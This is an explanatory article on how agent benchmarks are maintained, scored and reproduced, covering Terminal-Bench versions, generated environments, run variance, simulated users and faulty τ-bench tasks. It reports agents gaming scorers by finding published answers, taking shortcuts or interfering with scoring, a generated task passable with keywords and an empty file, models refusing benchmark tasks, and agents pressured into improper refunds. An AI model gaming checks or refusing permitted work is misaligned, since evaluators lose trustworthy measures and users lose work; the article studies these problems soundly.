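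Even careful review misses errors. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that the team checked the tasks in version 2.0 extensively by hand and with language models. It wanted to avoid the kind of problems found in an earlier task, which required downloading a YouTube video. A solution to that task could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Six months later, version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives three reasons for the fixes: outside software or services had changed, valid solutions ran out of time or computing resources, or the instructions did not match the tests.

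Fixes like these make it unclear which old scores still count. Since August 2026, Terminal-Bench has used its three-part version numbers to answer that question:

| Number that goes up | What changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, data, tools or computing resources | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The scorer | Re-score the saved output |
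| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, or repairs that do not affect results | Keep them |

The eight tasks removed in version 4.0 show how maintenance can affect a ranking. Two were removed because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts. Removing such tasks lowers those models' scores but can't change their order. Two more were removed because models refused to do them. This can change the order, since one model may refuse a task that another completes. The other four had public solutions or unresolved faults.

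New tasks can restore a test's ability to distinguish between systems. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points (33.8% to 21.1%) on the 74 tasks of version 3.0. More than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks for version 3.0, so renewing the test regularly requires many skilled people.

### Environments that a model generates

Language models can now do much of this work. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a request such as "generate 10 email management tasks" into working environments for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use email, calendars and other services. The system produced 1,040 environments in 18 hours for $80, or about 8 cents each. Li and colleagues estimate that a person needs about two hours to write one.

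A parser, which is a single call to a language model, first breaks the request into actions, objects and constraints. A generator then writes the instruction, the starting data and the scoring rules, and connects them to mock services that imitate products such as Gmail. A validator checks the result in three ways:

- Twelve structural checks look for faults such as missing fields, tools that do not exist, or a scoring rule that requires an action the safety rules forbid.
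- A coverage check confirms that every action, object and constraint in the request appears in the environment.
- A feasibility check asks a language model whether the task can be solved.

If an environment fails, ClawEnvKit tries up to three more times and then discards it. Unlike Terminal-Bench's reviewers, the validator does not carry out a worked solution, so the evidence that a task is solvable is one model's assessment.

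Li and colleagues compared 104 generated tasks with 104 that people had written for Claw-Eval, an earlier benchmark. All the generated tasks passed the structural checks because the system discards those that fail. A model judged how well each task's instructions, tools and scoring fitted together, and gave the generated tasks 0.59 out of 1 and the human-written ones 0.51. The judge could not read the scoring code of the human-written tasks, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap to this.

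They also checked whether the scorer had marked down correct work. They inspected 52 runs in which an agent had made at least ten tool calls and scored below 0.4, and traced every low score to a real error by the agent. This is good evidence that the low scores in those runs were correct, but they did not check for the opposite mistake, in which an agent gets credit for work it hasn't done.

One of their own examples seems open to that mistake. Each run receives the score

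$$R = \text{safety} \times (0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness})$$

Safety is 0 if the agent breaks a safety rule and 1 otherwise. Robustness is the share of simulated service errors from which the agent recovers, and it defaults to 1 if there were none. In the example, the agent has to repair a damaged database and report the results. It earns 45% of the completion score if its report contains terms such as "journal", "recovery" and "integrity", and another 5% if a file called recovered.db exists. A language model grades the report for the remaining 50%.

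An agent could therefore get half the completion score by using the right words and creating an empty file, even if the judge gave it no points. The task uses no mock services, so the robustness score is 1 and the total would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is above the 0.5 at which ClawEnvKit counts a run as solved by default. The task supplies only a text file with instructions and details of the database, and its description lists no damaged database to repair.

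Generating another batch of tasks can also change a ranking. Li and colleagues report that average scores on the full set and on the set of 104 differ by less than 2%. But in their results, MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6% on the full set, last of eight models, and 51.4% on the smaller set, which placed it fifth. Part of that difference could be chance, because the smaller set has only 104 tasks.

### Scoring the final state or the trajectory

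The choice of what to score affects both hand-written and generated tasks. Terminal-Bench mostly scores the final state, so an agent may use any method that produces the right files. This allows unusual solutions, but it can miss skipped steps, just as the refund scorer that inspects only the final database misses a skipped identity check.

Scoring by outcome and scoring by trajectory gave different results in tests of MOYA, a system of agents that manages cloud computing services. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) report in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* that the agents completed a high share of tasks when judged by outcome, but their trajectories showed that they often departed from security policies or skipped required validation steps.

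A ClawEnvKit calendar task shows why the path an agent takes can matter to users. The agent must list the week's meetings and email the outside guests without deleting any event. If it accidentally deletes a meeting and then recreates it, the final calendar looks right, but ClawEnvKit's safety rule against deletion reduces the score to 0. In a real calendar, the guests might already have received a cancellation, and then the stricter score would be better.

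Trajectory rules can also penalize good work. If a rule requires the agent to search the contacts list, an agent that finds the same address in an old email loses points for a harmless shortcut. Trajectory rules are safer when they cover only actions that are harmful or required in themselves, such as deleting records or checking a customer's identity, and the rest is judged by the result.

Scoring a trajectory also requires a reliable record. ClawEnvKit's mock services log each request they receive, so checks against the log give an agent no credit for an email it only claims to have sent. The Evaluation Context Protocol, which Wattamwar and colleagues proposed in August 2026, takes its record from the agent's side. It defines a common format for agents built with different software to report to an evaluator. The evaluator can start the agent, advance it by one step or reset it. After each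 step, the agent returns its visible answer, the tools it called and a summary of evidence about its decisions. The run fails if any required check fails.

The protocol does not require an agent to reveal its private reasoning, which makes it easier for companies to adopt. But evaluators must trust the agent's software to report every tool call. The format also leaves out what each tool returned, how long each step took and what it cost. Wattamwar and colleagues have written adapters for four agent frameworks but have not yet tested whether the protocol catches more faults than outcome scoring, or whether the same checks produce the same results across frameworks.

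### Whether a common platform narrows the field too early

A shared testbed makes some research easier, and researchers may neglect questions that it can't be used to study. The risk is greatest while a field is still working out what to measure. Six months after Terminal-Bench launched, Merrill and Shaw wrote that virtually every leading AI laboratory had used it. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for agents that use a terminal, and uses it as the main measure of its own training methods. Yet *TerminalWorld* (2026) objects that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' actual work.

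A platform's format can limit what researchers study in less visible ways. The Evaluation Context Protocol has no way to represent one agent delegating work to another, so it represents a team of agents as a single agent that calls tools. ClawEnvKit's tasks are designed to fit within 20 rounds of tool use, which excludes work that takes days or needs a person's approval halfway through.

People usually argue that parameters and new tasks keep a testbed open to new uses. GameBots supports this, since its combat game was turned into a detective game. Terminal-Bench does too. Its agents now submit musical scores, mechanical designs and mathematical proofs as well as code, and Harbor's newer format allows graded rewards in place of pass or fail.

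The reply is stronger for new subject matter than for new kinds of interaction, which a task author can't add without changing the platform. Tileworld's parameters, for example, can't be set to simulate a forest fire. Harbor's maintainers listed conversations with simulated users as future work before they began to support them. Portable tasks reduce this dependence on the platform, because a group that finds Harbor too restrictive can move its tasks to Inspect and build the missing kind of interaction there.

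## What makes testbed results repeatable

Suppose a laboratory reports that its agent handles 80% of the refund requests in a shared simulated shop. Anyone can download the shop and test the agent again, but they may get a different score even if the tasks are the same. How much the shared code helps depends on what they want to find out.

| Aim | What stays the same | What agreement would show |
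|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Everything the original group can control | The score was not a lucky run |
| Repeat the evaluation in another laboratory (replicability) | The tasks, agent and scorer, but not the computers, accounts or date | The score does not depend on one group's set-up |
| Reach the same conclusion with a different implementation | Only the question and the written description | The conclusion does not depend on the details of one program |

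A shared testbed makes an evaluation much easier to repeat. But it does little to show that a conclusion would hold in a different implementation, because laboratories that use the same faulty scorer will get the same wrong result.

### Random variation between runs

Language models usually generate each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this randomness changes agents' scores. They ran each of three open-weight models with each of two agent programs, which give a model its tools and control when it stops. Each combination attempted all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the set-up, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the lowest.

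A temperature of 0 should make a model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), but the scores still varied. The causes include tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how a server groups its requests. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second looked through a whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the problem.

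This variation determines how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs and δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The median σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

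Luck affects results more on a single task than across hundreds of problems, where good and bad luck can cancel out. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the programs on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

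Repeating the same tasks can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard includes at least five tries at each of its 89 tasks. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* treated those tasks as a sample from a larger population and found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents could be noise. A laboratory can ignore this uncertainty if it only wants to reproduce a score on the same 89 tasks, but not if it wants to know which agent is better at this kind of work.

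### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. A high pass@k helps a programmer who can check each attempt and keep a good one, but a shop that uses an agent to issue refunds needs a high pass^k, because each wrong refund affects a customer even if the others are correct.

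If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 32.8%.

These formulas can give very inaccurate results if p is the average score on a whole benchmark. An agent that averages 80% might solve every task four times out of five, or it might always solve 80% of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. Real agents tend to fall between these two cases. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, which gives a pass^5 of 46.9% and a pass@5 of 96.9%.

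Attempts at the same task may also share a cause of failure or affect each other. If a provider's servers are overloaded for an hour, five attempts made in that hour may all fail. Notes that an agent keeps between attempts, or a database that nobody has reset, can carry the effects of one attempt into the next.

To estimate either measure, evaluators can run every task m times, where m is at least k, and count the successes on task i as $c_i$. They then calculate a value for each task and average those values over all the tasks:

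$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k\ \text{on task}\ i = \binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k\ \text{on task}\ i = 1-\binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

The term $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k of the m runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs on a task. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 contain only successes, so the task's estimated pass^5 is 22.2%. All 252 contain at least one success, so its estimated pass@5 is 100%. An estimate from a single task is rough, but averaging over many tasks gives a more precise one.

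The method accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks, which can change the estimates a lot. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. Its estimated pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Applying the formulas for independent tries to the 34.4% average would have given 87.9% and 0.5%. The method can't correct for a server failure that affects several runs, so evaluators should reset the environment fully and spread the runs over time.

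### Simulated users, limits and changing environments

Replacing the language model that plays the user can change an interactive test's score more than random variation does. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the customer-service agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and had seven models play the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on the retail tasks ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each customer model attempted each task only once, but with 114 retail tasks, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of almost 30 points.

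Simulated users can also differ in ways that the score doesn't show. In 24.4% of the runs where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. The most common fault overall was giving information too early. One customer opened a phone-support conversation with a name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to ask for. This fault hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call on average when it succeeded with such customers. Two laboratories could therefore report the same score for tests that required different amounts of work from the agent. A language model judged whether customers had followed their instructions, and only one person checked a sample of its judgments.

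Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of simulated user. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents use apps on a user's behalf, the standard deviation between simulated users was 2.2 points, but the agent still scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5. *Lost in Simulation* reports that GPT-4o's score as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks differed by nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the customer.

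Computing resources can also affect the score of an agent that installs software and runs programs. Anthropic tested the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports that the score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits, and that the infrastructure error rate under the strictest limits was 5.8%. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while allowing more than that helped the agent solve tasks.

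The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, running the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then choosing settings that would not affect the scores. They gave agents eight hours per task. Leading models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A time limit can therefore change the gap between two models' scores, and so could a slow connection to a provider.

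Environments also change after a benchmark's release, as with the task that depended on YouTube's defences against bots. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) describes the audit that led to the repair of 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order (rank correlation 0.958). Some of the repairs were for other faults, so outdated software explains only part of the increase. The effect of changes to live websites is harder to measure, because an evaluator usually can't restore a page's earlier version for comparison.

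### One model with different adapters and agent programs

SWE-bench's scorer accepts only a patch, a strictly formatted list of lines to add and remove. The personal assistant OpenClaw normally answers in conversation, so it needs an adapter to take the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) compared two adapters on 350 coding tasks. With the minimal adapter, OpenClaw had to write the patch in its final reply. With the full one, OpenClaw edited the project's files, and the evaluation software produced the patch from the changes.

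In the paper's first version, OpenClaw running the model GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of the tasks with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. The revised version gives averages of 19.3% and 71.2% over three runs.

Most of the gap was due to formatting. The scorer couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches OpenClaw wrote through the minimal adapter, because of errors such as wrong line numbers. Of the patches it could apply, about 62% solved the task, compared with about 72% for the full adapter. The comparison is rough because OpenClaw may have written valid patches mainly for the easier tasks, and the adapters also differed in other ways. Still, the minimal adapter's 19% score greatly understates the model's coding ability.

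Zheng and colleagues then tested seven agent programs with each of three models. Every test used the same prompt, scorer and 60-minute limit, and each result was again an average of three runs. The best and worst programs were 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points apart with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, but its lead over another program, nanobot, was 10.3 points with Qwen and 2.1 points with DeepSeek. A program's advantage with one model is therefore a poor predictor of its advantage with another.

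The shared environments for tasks in languages other than Python also contained the projects' later history, including the correct fixes. Removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Qwen's by 2.0 in single runs. Two laboratories using the same task list could therefore measure different gaps between these models if only one had removed the history.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

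When each laboratory uses its own harness, nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, chose nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They looked for earlier results that used the same agent program with at least four of the models they planned to test, and found them for only two benchmarks. They built a common harness and used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on the nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000.

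To use the harness, a developer supplies a function that receives a task and returns an answer. The harness can start a separate computer for each task, record every model call and its cost, and pass the answer to the benchmark's scorer. Because it can run hundreds of computers at once, evaluations that used to take weeks now take hours.

The work exposed several faults that could have distorted published scores:

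- τ-bench's official code included an agent whose worked examples came from the test itself. The team had spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before an analysis of the logs revealed the problem, and it discarded the results.
- Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day the new version came out.
- OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other hosts, could by default send successive requests to copies of a model with different numerical precision.
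- Some agents failed silently when they exceeded a provider's limit on requests, and the scorer counted these failures as wrong answers.

Another laboratory could have rerun the faulty τ-bench agent and obtained the same scores, which would have made the error look like a real result. Finding the error required examining the trajectories.

A common harness let the team compare models under the same conditions and see what each result cost. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, two combinations of model and agent program scored within 2 points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

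Individual scores were still imprecise with the harness. Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so most results come from single runs. One of the main findings is that more reasoning effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, but many of those comparisons could have had the opposite result in another run. Two of the benchmarks have only 50 tasks, and a score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points.

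A common harness also can't control which version of a model a provider supplies. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names, but they had no record of which build of a model had answered, so the variation they measured includes any changes the providers made during the experiment.

### Earlier attempts to share agents and results

In *Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents* (2000), Bryson, Lowe and Stein proposed a public website for testbeds, the agents tested on them and the results. They suggested testbeds including Tileworld, chess and simulated robot football. They modelled the proposal on DELVE, a collection of machine-learning tests from the University of Toronto. DELVE required researchers to describe each method in enough detail for someone else to implement it and get similar results, which is a stronger requirement than sharing code.

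Bryson and colleagues also argued that other laboratories could replicate results from simulations precisely, unlike results from physical robots. This can be true of a program that runs on one computer from a recorded random seed (the number that determines its random choices), but not of an agent that relies on a hosted model.

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, gave researchers a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games. It became a standard test for reinforcement learning with neural networks. In 2018, Marlos Machado and colleagues showed that papers using the same games had followed different rules, for example on whether losing a life ended an attempt. The games were also deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues proposed common rules and a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous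 action.

In the same year, Peter Henderson and colleagues studied similar learning algorithms, mainly on simulated robots. They found that the random seed, the settings and the choice between implementations of the same algorithm could all change the results substantially. Kapoor and colleagues recount that Henderson's group called for multiple seeds, statistical tests and standardised reports.

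Researchers who evaluate agents have adopted some of this advice. Terminal-Bench publishes error margins based on repeated tries, and its version numbers show when a change requires new runs. Zheng and colleagues ran each task once for the first version of their paper and three times for the main comparisons in the revised version. But Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most papers on agents still report a single run per task.

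### What to record

Repeating an agent evaluation requires the code and the details below. The effects come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| What to record | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The number of runs per task, every result and the method for calculating error | 2.2 to 6.0 points between the highest and lowest of ten identical runs | Bjarnason and colleagues |
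| The simulated user's model, settings and instructions | Up to 29.8 points | Jain and Sandhu |
| The agent program and adapter, with their versions, prompts and tools | Up to 24.3 points between agent programs | Zheng and colleagues |
| The benchmark version, the list of tasks and any repairs | Up to 12 points | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Limits on time, memory, processors, spending and internet access | 6 points between resource settings | gu-log |
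| The number of timeouts, refusals and infrastructure errors, and how the scorer treated them | A 5.8% infrastructure error rate under strict limits | gu-log |
| The model's exact version, host, numerical precision, temperature and reasoning effort, and the dates of the runs | Unannounced changes of model, with no measured effect on scores | Kapoor and colleagues |

The record should also include the scorer's code and, if a model does the judging, that model's version and instructions.

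Jain and Sandhu give the exact version of the τ²-bench code they used, their two changes to it and the settings of each model. They mention, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the customer with extended thinking off because their software did not pass on that option. Without this detail, another laboratory might turn extended thinking on and not know why its score was different.

Zheng and colleagues published their commands, task lists, hardware details and prices. They sent all model requests through OpenRouter, so repeating their work exactly would also require knowing which host served each request and what precision it used.

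Researchers can't rerun a test on a model that its provider has withdrawn, even with a complete record of the original run. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their runs, so others can still search them for errors after the models are no longer available.

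## When testbed results fail to carry over to real use

Two laboratories can get the same score for a refund agent in a shared simulated shop and still not know how it would do with real customers. In their joint paper *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 14 No. 4, 1993), Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen debated how far results from simulated worlds generalize. They were discussing planning agents in small artificial worlds, but the same question applies to simulated tests of customer-service agents.

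### Hanks's objection

Hanks, of the University of Washington, examined two experiments with agents in Tileworld, a grid world that changes over time. He did not think the agents were significant progress in themselves, because their planning method was feasible only in such a simple world. The agents had at most four basic actions and never had to reason about indirect effects. They received complete, accurate information without using any resources to get it. Their goals all had the same form and barely affected one another. Cohen (1995) quotes Hanks's objection at length in *Ecological Validity*, a section of his textbook on experimental methods.

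A robot that delivers meals in a hospital has none of these advantages. It may have to travel to a ward to find out whether a patient has moved. If it blocks a corridor, it delays the staff, and two urgent deliveries may need the same lift.

Hanks allowed that Tileworld results might still "inform or constrain the design of a more interesting agent", but he thought researchers had to make the case for this with an "extensibility argument". Such an argument has three premises, which the table applies to the Tileworld finding that cautious agents do better than bold ones when the world changes quickly.

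| Premise | Applied to Tileworld | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The testbed reproduces a real feature of the world | Real surroundings also change while an agent thinks | Real changes follow patterns that an agent can learn, while Tileworld's are random |
| Researchers can study that feature apart from the others | Speed has the same effect whatever else varies | The effect of speed depends on something else, such as how fast the agent plans |
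| The finding survives when the missing features return | Caution still pays when information is costly | Each check on a hole takes a trip, so caution costs more than it saves |

A testbed can seem to include a feature of the real world and still get it wrong. In the workshop notes that Drummond and colleagues edited, David Chapman objected to uniform noise in simulated worlds. He argued that the world looks random to an agent mainly because the agent doesn't know the causes of events. A hospital robot could learn that most meal orders arrive before noon and wait near the kitchen. If a simulation spreads the orders evenly over the day, the robot has no pattern to learn, and the experiment can't show how much such learning would help.

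If Chapman is right, transfer can also fail in the opposite direction from the one that worried Hanks. A good design may do badly in a testbed that lacks the patterns the design relies on, and researchers may then discard it. Chapman concluded that no single domain could be an accurate benchmark. He wanted a suite of tests that varied in both the resources they offered an agent and the difficulties they posed.

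Bryson and colleagues warn that researchers who test two changes to a system separately will not notice if one helps only when the other is present. Suppose an agent with a slow planner scores 60 when it finishes each plan and 50 when it reconsiders after every step. With a fast planner, the scores are 62 and 75. Reconsidering lowers the score by 10 points with the slow planner and raises it by 13 with the fast one, so it has no single effect that could carry over to a richer world. Like Hooker, Bryson and colleagues recommend factorial experiments.

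A finding can also depend on something the testbed leaves out, in which case no experiment inside the testbed will reveal the problem. The early Tileworld agents seemed to gain little from their filter for new holes, apparently because they deliberated quickly. An agent that needs several minutes to compare its options might benefit from the same filter.

### The case for control

Hanks's co-authors had both built simulated worlds that let them vary one thing at a time. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) used theirs to evaluate a strategy for deciding when an agent should deliberate. A rival approach was to work out every decision in advance and build it into the agent, but they considered it an open question whether that could work in complex domains. Tileworld couldn't settle the question, but it could show when deliberation helped under conditions the experimenter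 had set.

Cohen's forest-fire simulator, Phoenix, gave experimenters similar control over a more realistic problem. A script fixed when and where a fire started, how the wind behaved and how many bulldozers were available. In one scripted scenario, the wind shifts and a fire that had threatened forest begins to threaten populated areas. An experimenter could run this scenario with a fast-thinking fireboss and then repeat it with a slow one, which isn't possible with a real fire in Yellowstone. Phoenix recorded how long planned actions waited before the agent carried them out and how much forest burned. If both rose with the slow fireboss and nothing else changed, the experimenter had evidence that slow thinking caused the greater losses.

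Cohen and Adele Howe wanted evaluation in general to work this way, measuring the suspected cause as well as performance. This is the best reply to Hanks. A score alone doesn't show which features of the testbed produced it, so an argument that a result will transfer needs an explanation of the result. Researchers need control to test that explanation.

Researchers who experiment with physical robots still have to show that their results carry over to real use. Bryson and colleagues review the usual objections to simulations, including that researchers who control both the problem and the solution can deceive themselves. Many researchers used physical robots to avoid this. But Bryson and colleagues point out that money, technology and researchers' time limit what a robot can do, and that its senses are unlikely to be nearly as rich as a real animal's. A result from a robot in a laboratory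 corridor may not hold in a hospital either.

Cohen returned to the problem in his textbook, through a conversation between two invented friends. Fred thinks AI programs are too complicated for simple experiments to reveal much. Abigail replies that people are complicated too, and psychologists still experiment on them. Cohen agreed with Abigail that control is possible, since random sampling can take care of most factors an experimenter doesn't set directly. But he shared Fred's concern about relevance, and borrowed the psychologists' term "ecological validity" for it.

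His example came from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's *Cognition and Reality* (1976). Neisser criticised experiments with the tachistoscope, a device that shows an image for a fraction of a second. The image has no connection with what comes before or after it, and the person watching can only start and end the trials. Neisser accepted that such experiments might reveal how some mechanism works, but thought their relevance to normal perception was "far from clear". Cohen considered this the same complaint as Hanks's.

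Cohen warned that a well-designed experiment could still be "utterly vacuous" and suggested that the best protection was to start from a real research question. This is sensible advice for choosing experiments, but a result can answer a question that many researchers share and still not hold outside the testbed.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

A simulated airline has many more parts than Tileworld, and a fault in any of them can stop results from carrying over to the real job. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found faults in 25 of the tasks.

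They found them in four steps:

1. They searched for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which the more capable agents failed relatively often. A wrong answer key can produce the second pattern, because an agent that follows the airline's policy more reliably will contradict the key more often.
2. They used these cases to write a rubric, a set of written rules for telling a faulty task from an agent's mistake.
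3. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric to failed runs. Each had the transcript, the policy and the answer key. It flagged a task only if the agent had complied with the policy, had reasonably done what the customer asked, and had most likely failed because of the task itself.
4. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
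| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the task doesn't specify which |
| The database or the grading is wrong | 8 | A traveller's date of birth differs between the key and the records |

The conflicts with policy are especially damaging because τ-bench is supposed to test whether an agent follows its policy, and on those nine tasks an agent could pass only by breaking that policy.

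The models were useful for finding possibly faulty tasks but unreliable for deciding which ones were faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, and Sonnet flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. By the researchers' standard, 12 of GPT-5's flags and 9 of Sonnet's were therefore false alarms. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. A team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks, where chance alone would give about 25. Both teams flagged 20 tasks, and at least one of them flagged 29, so the share of faulty tasks is between 40% and 58%, depending on whose judgment one accepts.

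Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as capability that the benchmark had hidden. The arithmetic suggests a more limited conclusion. Each half of the benchmark has 25 tasks, so if x is the average pass^5 on the faulty half,

$$20.8 = \frac{40.0 + x}{2}, \qquad x = 1.6$$

The agents almost never succeeded consistently on the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks halved the denominator but took away almost no successes. This correction is fair because agents shouldn't be penalized for a wrong answer key, but it doesn't show how they would do on repaired versions of the tasks. Their average over the full 50 tasks could range from 20%, if they failed every repaired task, to 70%, if they always passed them.

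The corrected figure may also be too high. The models looked for faults only in failed runs, so they could not find tasks that an agent had passed without doing the work. Any such tasks the researchers missed are still among the remaining 25.

### Simulated customers who push back

A customer-service agent can pass sound tasks and still be easy to talk into breaking the rules. To measure this, Kirgis and colleagues took 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, in which the simulated customer is told to press for something the policy forbids. They then used a language model to search the logs and count the cases in which the agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade under pressure. They excluded cases in which the agent broke the policy without any pressure.

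Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but customers were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to give way. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 13 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can score well on τ-bench and then fail in a deployment where customers more often press for exceptions. But 13 of the 25 sound tasks already include such pressure, and it is unlikely that more than half of an airline's customers would demand exceptions. A more likely problem is that all failures count equally in the score. If an agent wrongly refuses a valid request, the customer can still ask for a human, but if it grants an improper refund, the airline has already given away money. An airline would need to know how often each kind of failure happens and what it costs, and pass^5 doesn't measure either.

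The results also depend on how well a language model imitates a determined customer. In τ-bench's airline tasks, some simulated customers departed from their instructions. One confused the direction of a flight, and another cancelled a booking instead of requesting a travel certificate. Jain and Sandhu found, using seven customer models, that simulated customers often departed from their instructions even in conversations where the agent succeeded.

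Kirgis and colleagues compared agents with one another but did not compare simulated customers with real ones. Replacing InteractiveWorld's simulated wearer with people made little difference for three of four assistants, but those people had nothing at stake. Someone whose holiday depends on an exception may argue for longer, call again the next day or give a false reason for cancelling. An airline could test how much this matters by giving the same agents both simulated and real customers and comparing how often they grant improper exceptions.

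### Scorers that accept unusable work

A scorer can be correct about everything it checks and still accept work that its user would reject. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, of coding solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The projects' maintainers would not have merged about half of them. Many of their objections were that the code was hard to read, of poor quality or out of line with the project's standards, which the tests don't measure.

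If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions from an agent that passes 80% of the tasks, only about 40% of its attempts would produce code they would accept. An agent that passes 70% of the tasks would rank higher if two-thirds of its passing solutions were acceptable, because it would produce usable code on about 47% of the tasks. Maintainers also reject some human contributions, so not all of these rejections reflect a weakness specific to AI agents.

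Agents can also pass a test without doing the task as intended. Kirgis and colleagues drew on hundreds of logs and on reports from several testing organisations to collect cases in which agents had found published answers, taken shortcuts that satisfied the scorer or interfered with the scoring. Passing in these ways takes some ability other than the one the test is supposed to measure.

Other faults make agents look worse than they are:

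| Test | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST, METR's set of software tasks | An error in the scoring | Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance underestimated by 16% |
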